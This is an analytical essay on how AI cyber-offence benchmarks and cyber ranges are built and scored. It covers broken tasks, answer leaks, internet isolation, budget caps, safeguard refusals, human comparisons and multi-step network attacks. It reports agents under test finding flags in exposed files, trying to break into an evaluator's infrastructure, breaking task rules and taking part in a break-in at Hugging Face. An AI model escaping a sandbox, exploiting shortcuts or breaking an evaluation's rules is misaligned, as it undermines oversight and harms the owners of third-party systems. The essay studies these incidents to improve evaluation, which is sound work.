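Unsolvable tasks put a ceiling on the score. If $b$ of $N$ tasks are impossible and an agent solves a share $s$ of the others, its pass rate is

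$$s\left(1-\frac{b}{N}\right).$$

If ten of 100 tasks are impossible, an agent that solves half of the working tasks scores 45%, and a perfect agent scores 90%. Someone who doesn't know about the broken tasks might conclude that the best agents could still improve. Shortcuts can hide the problem by raising the score again. If the first agent also looks up the answers to five more tasks, it scores 50%, which equals its true success rate on the working tasks.

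The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, from Zhu and colleagues' paper on rigorous benchmarks, covers faults that make scores too high or too low. It has two main conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A task lacks task validity if its server is down or its environment exposes the answer. The checklist also covers how clearly a benchmark's designers report its limits.

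Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. Cybench passed every task check, including isolation, but lost points for lacking protection against contamination. CAISI later found that its agents had discovered a Cybench flag in an accessible configuration file. That file may have come from CAISI's own setup. Either way, evaluators have to check isolation in every installation, because the benchmark's original design doesn't guarantee it.

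The checklist recommends looking for odd results in trial runs. If an agent keeps failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the faulty outbound-server check was discovered because an agent running on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding on a complex task that required building a malicious web server.

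Their account also helps interpret the two corrections, which they report lowered scores by up to 32.5% and 10%. The fix to the database check affected nine of the 40 tasks, and the fix to the outbound-server check affected three. Changing nine tasks can lower the full benchmark score by at most 22.5 percentage points, so 32.5% can't be a fall in points across all 40. If it refers to the nine tasks alone, the full benchmark score would fall by about seven points.

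The new version also fixes several smaller faults. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let agents open the administrator's page without a password. One version of an application contained the vulnerabilities for several tasks, so the designers had to restrict it to prevent an agent from solving all of those tasks at once.

Corrections like these help only if evaluators adopt them. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI was still using CVE-Bench v1.0 in February 2026, when its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex reported a score of 90.0% on 34 of the 40 tasks. Version 2.1 had also replaced one of the success criteria, so a model that scores below 90.0% on the current version could still be better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

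Even a corrected grader may pass runs that don't exploit the intended flaw. CAISI found that 4.8% of runs on its private version of CVE-Bench passed by crashing the target with generic attacks. It has since added a rule that counts such runs as failures. Enforcing the rule requires reading each run's record, as ExploitGym's judge does.

### What it costs to cut off the internet

Removing internet access prevents most lookups and protects other people's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test. Isolation matters for valid scores as well as safety, because an agent that can leave the test environment may get its score without solving the task.

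Broken tasks can make isolation more important. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. After a separate incident in July 2026, AISI found that faulty prompts had led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its rules. But some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the incident.

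But real attackers, defenders and capture-the-flag contestants use the internet. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used it most often to install software. On security tasks, they also consulted documentation and looked up large numbers in a public database of factorisations, which is a normal step in some cryptography puzzles. Without internet access, an agent may fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on because it wanted to test models under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

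Whether blocking published answers makes a test less realistic depends on the skill under test. Someone attacking an unknown flaw has no published solution to look up, so blocking the solution to a contest puzzle makes the test more realistic. For a known flaw in common software, attackers can often find a public analysis or even a working exploit. Blocking those makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can write an exploit itself, but the score will then understate what an attacker could do with the agent's help.

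As a compromise, CAISI runs coding evaluations completely offline but lets agents in security evaluations install packages and visit an approved list of sites. This keeps most of the legitimate uses CAISI observed. However, the agent in Lee and colleagues' experiment got every flag in NYU CTF Bench by installing packages. A private copy of the packages that the tasks need would be safer than a public package service, although the evaluator would have to guess which ones an agent might want.

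Instructions are easy to add to these controls, but they should forbid only what the evaluator means to forbid. CAISI originally told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up additional details about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. An agent that followed the rule strictly might have avoided the source code and scored lower than one that ignored the rule. The revised instructions explicitly allow agents to download and inspect the code, but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or exploits for it.

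## When is a comparison between models, or with people, fair?

A comparison between two agents can be unfair even when both earned their scores honestly on tasks that work. Evaluators use "fair" in at least three ways. *Identical conditions* means every competitor gets the same tasks, tools, instructions and budget. *Equal elicitation* means the evaluator works equally hard to get the best performance out of each one. *Equal access* means agents and people can see and do the same things in a task and face the same difficulties.

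An evaluator often can't give models identical conditions, measure the best each can do, and keep the test realistic all at once. In the Cybench terminal experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had identical terminals, but GPT-4o repeatedly omitted the newline needed to run a command. Tuning the scaffold to each model would have given a better measure of what each could do, but the conditions would then have differed. Realism complicates the choice because a real attacker might tune the scaffold less than the evaluator does, or much more.

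Differences in elicitation can affect scores more than differences between models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) notes that GPT-4o's score on the high-school tasks of InterCode-CTF rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. A developer that spends five weeks on the agent for its own model and an afternoon on the agent for a rival's model could therefore report a large gap between two equally capable models.

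Petrov and Volkov suggest letting outside teams compete for prizes to get the most out of AI. In their first contest, one team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another entrant had spent 17, and both agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The extra effort may have mattered more on harder tasks. But an open contest compares agents, and each agent combines a model with whatever its builder added. In the contest described in AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, the platform runs every agent in an isolated sandbox with a time budget, while builders can choose the model and tools. The results allow a fair comparison of builders, but they don't rank the models.

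### Turns or dollars?

"The same budget" can mean the same number of turns or the same amount of money. If model A solves a task in 50 turns at $0.05 each and model B solves it in 20 turns at $0.20 each, A takes more turns but costs less ($2.50 against $4.00).

| | Turns needed | Total cost | With a 40-turn cap | With a $3 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | $2.50 | Fails | Passes |
| Model B | 20 | $4.00 | Passes | Fails |

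Each cap is the same for both models, but the two caps produce opposite results. A 40-turn cap lets A spend up to $2 and B up to $8, while a $3 cap gives A 60 turns and B only 15. Both models would pass with 50 turns and $4, so the ranking comes entirely from the choice of cap.

When Zhuo and colleagues built EnIGMA+, they replaced EnIGMA's limit of $3 per task with a limit of 40 turns. They say this is fairer, because a dollar limit treats models differently if their prices differ. This makes sense for comparing what models can do, since a price cut can raise a model's score under a dollar limit without any change in the model. But the amount of work in a turn also varies. A model can write ten words or ten thousand before it acts, so a turn limit favours models that get more done per turn. A company or attacker paying to run a model will usually care more about the cost in dollars.

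A token limit counts long reasoning that a turn limit ignores, but models split text into tokens differently, and their providers charge different prices per token. A time limit is convenient for comparisons with people, but the score then depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how long the interface makes the model and the person wait.

In their July 2026 study, Kassianik and colleagues used cost as the common limit, allowing most models $2.10 for each run on Cybench. They then replayed the finished runs with a limit of $0.80, counting a run as failed once its cost exceeded that.

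| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The order is the same at both limits, but the gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Opus 4.8 shrinks from about 20 points to 12. These two models resemble A and B in the example, since Flash averaged about 145 tool calls per run and Opus 24, and each Opus call cost nearly 12 times as much. A 40-turn cap could have put Opus ahead, because it would have cut short many of Flash's runs and probably few of Opus's.

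Replaying runs is much cheaper than repeating them, but it may underestimate what a model can do with less money. The agents weren't told their budgets, and an agent told it had only 80 cents might have spent them differently. The effect of a budget also depends on the task. On Boss of the SOC, the contest where agents search a company's security logs, doubling Flash's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

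Kassianik and colleagues also found that some models could answer many of the log questions without seeing the logs. From the question text alone, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With the logs and tools, they earned 81.0% and 88.4%. Contamination is a likely cause because the contest is old and public, though some of these answers may have been good guesses. The two models therefore had different amounts of investigating to do on the same questions.

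Readers can't correct for any of this unless they know what resources went into a score. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) complain in *Cybersecurity AI* that AI developers leave out costs and token counts, and that Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included tasks with up to 30 attempts. They are promoting their own cheaper system, CAI, but the complaint is reasonable.

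### Refusals and safeguards

Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench in the same July 2026 study because it refused the task in all 117 runs, before making any tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 runs and scored 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol scored 87.2% in a new set of runs.

Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, because other things may have changed between the two dates. Sol's score on the log questions, for example, fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period. But the first set of Cybench runs had so many refusals that verification is the most likely explanation for most of the Cybench jump.

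Refusals counted as failures, and a run ended at the first refusal the software detected. The resulting score is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary customer gets from a model without rephrasing the request, but a poor measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the refused runs doesn't solve the problem. Sol would then have 11 successes in 11 runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra would have 77 in 78, or 99%, although Terra scored 85.5% in the later set. The runs that the models didn't refuse were probably easier than average.

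Developers can test their own models with weaker safeguards, but outside evaluators usually have to use the public version. For example, Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* notes that one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was running with reduced cyber refusals. A table that mixes developers' and outside evaluators' results may therefore compare one model's full ability with what another's safeguards allow. Switching safeguards off for every model gives a better comparison of ability, and leaving them on gives a better comparison of what the public can use.

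Counting service failures against a model is fair when comparing services, but not when comparing the models' skills. Six of MiniMax M3's 117 Cybench runs ended in connection or provider errors, and the researchers counted them as failures, which could have lowered its score by up to five percentage points.

### Palisade's two contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held a contest called AI vs. Humans. Petrov and Volkov, who organised it for Palisade, wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to compete. They used only cryptography and reverse engineering tasks that a team could solve on its own computer, without interacting with a remote target. They also set the difficulty so that one of their existing agents would solve about half the tasks.

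The AI teams did much better than that. Four of the seven agents in Palisade's results solved 19 of the 20 tasks, and the best came 20th. That puts it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one task. The second figure is more informative, because teams that solved none may not have tried.

A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 teams. Its Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 tasks in the first contest, solved five of 62 in this one. Petrov and Volkov attribute their agents' poor results to the roughly two thirds of challenges that required interaction with external machines, which the agents weren't built for. The challenges were also more varied than in the first contest, so this limitation may not explain the whole drop.

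The best AI entrant, CAI, solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. But *CAI* (2025), written by its developers, reports that it was in 22nd place when they stopped it after three hours. Other teams kept overtaking it during the rest of the contest, which lasted several days. Neither rank is a fair comparison with people, because the final rank compares three hours of work with several days, and the early rank compares an agent working at full speed with people who were pacing themselves.

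The same problem affects other contests. At an industrial-security contest run by Dragos, CAI led after seven hours, stopped after 24 of the 48 hours, and finished sixth. Claude, competing against about 180 teams at an Airbnb event, solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th, so its early rank reflected speed on easier tasks and would have been a bad forecast of its final rank.

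### Claude's record, and what it didn't have to do

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. In the two collegiate contests, student teams kept a network running while the organisers' experts attacked it.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Western collegiate defence qualifier, February | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, for high-school students, March | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 challenges |
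| AI vs. Humans, March | 30th of 161 after a late start, with 19 of 20 challenges |
| Western collegiate defence regional, March | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb, June | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 challenges |

Several of these results partly reflect how Claude was connected to the contest. At the defence qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool for running terminal commands. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed slowly while a researcher described the challenges to it in a chat window, and much faster once it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system with security tools. During the regional, Claude never logged in to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text. The animation filled Claude's context, the scaffold summarised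 it for a fresh copy of Claude, and the new copy lost track of the login attempt.

Other differences helped Claude. At the qualifier, the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the students. At the regional, it didn't have to defend physical devices such as vulnerable security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the students' setup. We can't assume these advantages cancel out the bad tool and the aquarium, because nobody knows how many points any of them was worth.

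The argument for adapting a task to agents is that it removes incidental difficulties, such as Claude's outdated tool. In *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a person sometimes did this by pasting challenges into ChatGPT and showing it the error message when a solution failed. GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of that year's hardest contests. Requiring it to use the contest website by itself might have tested its browsing more than its cryptography.

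The argument against is that some of these difficulties are part of the job, and people still have to deal with them. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes one example, the March 2026 regional, from the attackers' side. Anthropic's team of 30 to 40 Claude agents finished fifth of nine, but it didn't have to run the camera, the thermal printer or the control panel for a simulated power plant, because its setup couldn't connect to them. Attackers used the other teams' panels to set off lights and sirens, and teams that unplugged them lost points. The students therefore had more equipment to defend and more distraction. They could also use Claude, with $100 of credit per team, so the contest didn't compare AI with unaided people.

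Choosing suitable tasks is different from excusing one side from part of a task. In AI vs. Humans, people and agents faced the same 20 puzzles, so the ranking is a fair comparison on cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that a team can solve locally. It doesn't establish that the agents would beat the same people at hacking in general, as the Cyber Apocalypse results show. At the regionals, the two sides had different amounts of work, so the ranks aren't a fair comparison even within the contest.

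Adapted tasks are therefore better for comparing a particular skill. They are also useful for estimating risk if an attacker could make the same adaptation, which may be as easy as pasting a puzzle into a chat window. The original tasks are better for deciding whether an agent could take over a job as it exists now. Even the aquarium should stay in that case, because an administrator's agent might encounter something equally odd on a real server. If an evaluator has to adapt the task for agents, having some people attempt the adapted version too would show how much easier it has become.

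### NeuroGrid and the disappearing human baseline

Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. AI teams and human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges in separate versions of the contest. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge, and reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams.

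That ratio depends heavily on which teams are included and how Hack The Box averaged the results. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% on average and human teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7.

Hack The Box also calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose AI teams solve two challenges 40% and 10% of the time, and human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios of AI to human solve rates are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is about 2.4 times the human teams' (25% against 10.5%).

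The AI advantage was smaller among the strongest teams. In the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. The top AI teams were about four times as fast, based on median times among the teams that solved each challenge. The speed difference across all teams is less clear, because Hack The Box's briefing reports that the AI teams were 1.4 times as fast, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

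Teams in NeuroGrid chose which side to enter, so they may have differed in skill and motivation as well as in their use of AI, although Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison. Money also limited some of the AI teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) reports finishing fifth after starting with a free model and holding back the more expensive ones. 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges. The best AI result may therefore understate what the same models could have done with more money.

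The "AI teams" weren't purely AI either. 0ca solved nothing by hand but encouraged agents to try new approaches when they gave up, and Hack The Box describes the teams as having a human in the loop. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, argue that a flag alone can't show whether the model or the person steering it deserves the credit. Their contest separates human-guided, autonomous and mixed entries. Teams must submit their conversation logs or agent records, and a flag that doesn't follow from the recorded work earns nothing.

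It is just as hard to confirm that a human team worked without AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models but says the organisers won't enforce the ban. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie describes a way to look for violations. Some challenges in that contest would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time, so the organisers used very fast answers to choose which teams to examine more closely.

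Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for company teams allowed AI as an assistant but put autonomous solving out of scope. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts, which submitted 4.2% of the flags. AI probably contributed to more than that, because a person who got help from a chatbot would have submitted the flag from an ordinary account. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, but strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. Hack The Box says its data can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in the challenges, the teams and their preparation.

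"People with AI" can also mean anything from people with a chatbot, as in RAND's study, to people running dozens of agents in parallel. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that sixteen teams solved everything at the 2026 BSidesSF contest, and that the top ten had fully automated the work. Speed broke the ties, so teams could improve their rank by paying for more agents and faster processors. The writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. On that estimate, an agent that came 75th in 2026 would be roughly as good as a person who came fifth the year before.

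## Do results in a simplified environment predict results in a realistic one?

An agent's score in one contest can fail to predict even its score in another. Palisade's agent solved nearly all the puzzles it could work on locally, then failed most of a contest where many challenges involved other machines. A company network differs from a puzzle in more ways than having other machines. The evidence so far suggests that scores on simple tasks give a rough idea of which models are more capable, but a pass rate is not the chance of breaking into a real network. That chance may be lower because a security team is watching, or higher because an attacker has more time and information than the evaluator gave the agent.

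### What isolated puzzles leave out

AISI began with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which suited its short tests before a model's release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about AISI's own tests, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute was shifting most of its new work to cyber ranges. The table lists the complaints about typical CTF tasks and how a range can address each.

| Typical CTF task | What the agent avoids | What a range can add |
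|---|---|---|
| One operating system, usually Linux | Windows and the specialised systems in factories | Virtual machines running different operating systems |
| A flat network where every container can see every other | Working out how to get from one part to another | Firewalls between groups of machines |
| Few false leads | Exploring, giving up on a route and going back | Useless machines, and clues in one place that matter in another |
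| No monitoring | Staying hidden | Defensive tools that show whether the agent set off an alarm |
| Success means finding a string | Getting data out or changing anything | A check for the effect itself, for example on a simulated industrial controller |

Ghanem concedes that a builder could fix any one of these problems in an ordinary CTF task, for instance by adding a monitor or some decoy machines, but builders usually don't. Contest organisers leave out false leads, for example, because searching through useless machines is boring for players. An agent doesn't get bored, so it might have a large advantage over a person at this sort of work.

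AISI runs a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, on powerful physical servers and builds the whole network inside it. This lets the builders control every connection and install unpatched software fairly safely. AISI decided against keeping its containers and adding software to separate them into smaller networks, because containers would still have made it hard to run anything other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically.

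Building a realistic environment requires skilled labour above all, and people who know how to build a realistic company network are mostly busy defending real ones. Many existing ranges were built to train people, and they often limit what the trainee can do in order to demonstrate one flaw. Software can generate networks, as it did for most of MHBench, but Ghanem argues that it is hard to generate a coherent story this way. In a real company, for example, a document on one machine might explain how another part of the network is laid out, and somebody has to plan such connections.

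The ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, so they didn't test whether an agent could trick an employee into giving up a password. In May 2026, more than a year after the talk, AISI still described its two ranges as undefended. Its best-known results from that spring therefore come from networks that had several of the improvements in the table but no defenders.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

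The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. In earlier tests reported by gentic.news, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few runs, some of these differences could be chance.

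Since most attempts fell short, AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, up to 100 million. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that point, and that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. A small budget can therefore understate how much a new model improves on its predecessor.

AISI gives the same models a set of narrower tasks, each with one self-contained target and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Six of these tasks should each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Yet GPT-5.5 failed to finish The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, even with a much larger token budget.

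A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If an attack has $n$ steps and the agent completes each one with an independent probability $q$, it completes the whole attack with probability $q^n$. For an attack with 32 steps:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that scores 98% on steps tested separately finishes the attack about twice as often as one that scores 96%. The calculation may also explain why extra tokens help so much. If an agent with a 90% success rate per step has enough tokens for a second independent try at every step, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 3% to 72%.

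Real steps aren't equally hard or independent. One difficult step may stop nearly every run, and an agent that gets stuck may find another route. The formula is therefore not useful for forecasting a particular result, but it shows why a high score on separate tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete a long attack.

Scores on the simple tasks put the models in broadly the right order. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, gentic.news gives scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. (AISI has also reported 73% for Mythos Preview.) GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first two models to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.4 had not finished it. But no one could have predicted from the CTF scores alone that the step from 52% to about 70% would separate the models that finished it from the one that had not.

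### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

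| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | | |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

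The result is more informative because AISI didn't plant a route. When designers plant a route, they know the attack is possible, and the clues they leave tend to lead towards it. In Zero Energy, the models had to find weaknesses that AISI hadn't planted. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

The test still differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start.

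The error matters more if the successful attacks needed that access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures show that the access alone wasn't enough to succeed. Real networks contain similar mistakes, so the error doesn't make the range unrealistic, but the models attacked a weaker network than the one the reviewers had approved. Only a rerun with the error corrected would show how much weaker it was.

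Even with these limits, the result shows that a model can repeatedly get through a fairly well-secured network without human help, for less than the price of a cheap laptop. It also rules out one reassuring explanation of the earlier successes, that agents could finish a range only by following clues left for them.

This result would have been hard to predict from simpler tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, single-skill challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in both network attack simulation and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Sol's was 94% and 85%. The gap was much larger on the full network in Zero Energy, where Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The two organisations used different tasks, but the calculation for long attacks would lead us to expect a large gap when one model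 is close to perfect on each step and the other is slightly less reliable.

The range's builders were surprised too. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Success on one range doesn't reliably predict success on another, either. Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's original ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and the later Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security measures, but neither completed the institute's hardest range.

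### What defenders would change

The missing security team matters more for Zero Energy because Astra, the newer model, is better than Sol at breaking in but barely better at evasion, the skill of avoiding detection and other defences. In Irregular's tests, Astra's success rate on evasion was 52%, against 51% for Sol. Astra's perfect record on an unmonitored network may therefore overstate how much more dangerous it is than Sol to a company with good monitoring.

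Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network that follows such practices can still be easier to attack than a target with every available protection switched on.

Defenders would also make speed more important, so two models with perfect scores on a network without defenders could perform very differently on one with them. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. An attack lasting $t$ hours then goes unnoticed with probability $0.95^t$. At the median times on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would go unnoticed about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 11%. The 5% is invented, and a careful agent might be harder to notice than a fast one.

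In its June 2026 study, RAND concludes that evaluators need to add active defenders because passive targets are becoming too easy for agents. People had almost never solved the study's harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour and needed human help only when a process hung.

RAND infers that unskilled attackers can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That is reasonable for systems that, like the challenges, have a known flaw and no one monitoring them. The inference is harder to extend to organisations that monitor their networks. RAND also points out that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI gives to defenders.

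RAND observed that a model made faster progress on a target because a different model had already attacked it and left some of its work behind. If this happens in a benchmark, the evaluator hasn't reset the target properly, and the second model's score is too high. A company that only partly cleans up after a real attack may likewise make the next one easier.

RAND acknowledges that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A simulated defender costs less. Adding one to NetSecGame halved GPT-4's win rate, but the size of that drop can't be used to predict how a defender would affect a current model on a real network.

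It is also unclear how skilled the simulated defenders should be. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The attackers gained extensive control at both organisations, but only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. A cyber range with no monitoring would have been a fairly good model of the other organisation. Evaluators could cover more of this variation by running the same attack with no monitoring, with automatic alerts and with a team that responds.

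### AgentCyberRange and the two stages of an attack

Most of AISI's evidence comes from ranges that other laboratories can't run. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an open alternative that separates an attack into two stages. In web exploitation, the agent looks for flaws in a public website. In post-exploitation, it uses an initial foothold to take over other machines inside the network.

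The first stage has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Eighteen were unknown to the public when the researchers collected them, 56 were already public, and the researchers added the other 36. The second stage has eight networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some machines restart during the test, so the agent needs a way to get back in. Some networks have antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

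Six combinations of model and scaffold attempted the tasks, with limits of 150 steps in the first stage, 500 in the second, and two hours in both. GPT-5.5 in Codex performed best. The table gives its average success rate over three runs, first with only a starting address and then with detailed hints.

| Stage | Starting address only | With detailed hints | What the hints reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
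| Web exploitation | 16.1% | 33.0% | The vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each |
| Post-exploitation | 31.7% | 46.3% | The layout of the network and specific weaknesses |

The higher score in the second stage doesn't mean that stage is easier. The agent had more than three times as many steps there, and its score was the number of machines it compromised, not the number of flaws as in the first stage.

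The hints show where the agents had trouble. In the first stage, most of them improved a lot once they knew which pages were vulnerable, and learning the type of flaw added less. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. A puzzle that begins at the vulnerable page removes the need to search for it. In the second stage, a map of the network didn't help several agents much, because they still had to work out which machines to attack and how to connect the steps.

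One task that the agents failed needed the kind of planning that Ghanem wanted ranges to test. The agent was supposed to break into a company wiki, find login details there, use them to read the source code of another application, and exploit a flaw in that code. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so they never found the next step. PentestGPT V2, a specialist system, failed as well. Agents also wasted many steps on decoys.

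When antivirus software in these networks removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly get back in. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots (fake services meant to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are learning to adapt to defences but aren't yet disciplined enough to stay hidden. Only some of the networks include the simulated defender, so the overall score doesn't show how much the defender reduced the agents' success.

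The same model in the same scaffold solved 92.3% of the XBOW tasks in Dhakal and colleagues' tests, but found only 16.1% of the flaws in the real applications. These percentages are not directly comparable, because XBOW counts solved applications rather than individual flaws, and the real applications have about seven flaws each. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 real applications (80%). The drop from 92.3% to 16.1% therefore does not prove that simplified tasks are almost useless for predicting results on real applications.

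Which figure matters depends on how the agent is used. A company auditing its website wants the agent to find every flaw, so 16.1% is a poor result. An attacker may need only one flaw, although some of the flaws wouldn't be enough to take over a machine. The real applications were harder by either measure, but much of the apparent drop in performance comes from comparing results that count different things.

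Liu and colleagues don't claim to cover every kind of attack, and they leave out phishing, Windows domains (which many companies use to manage accounts on their networks) and attacks on cloud accounts. Their networks consist of containers, so they address Ghanem's complaints about flat networks and false leads better than the complaint about operating systems.

### Errors in both directions

Simplified tests can understate an agent's capabilities, although people often assume they overstate them. Removing defenders, planting flaws and starting the agent inside the network do make it look more capable, but other simplifications hold it back, and their effects can be just as large.

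Time limits are the clearest case of a simplification that can make agents look less capable than they would be in a realistic environment. AgentCyberRange stops every run after two hours, although a real attacker on an unwatched network would have no reason to stop then. With the same limit on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12, because its fastest success took more than five hours. Some agents that fail on AgentCyberRange might also have succeeded with more time.

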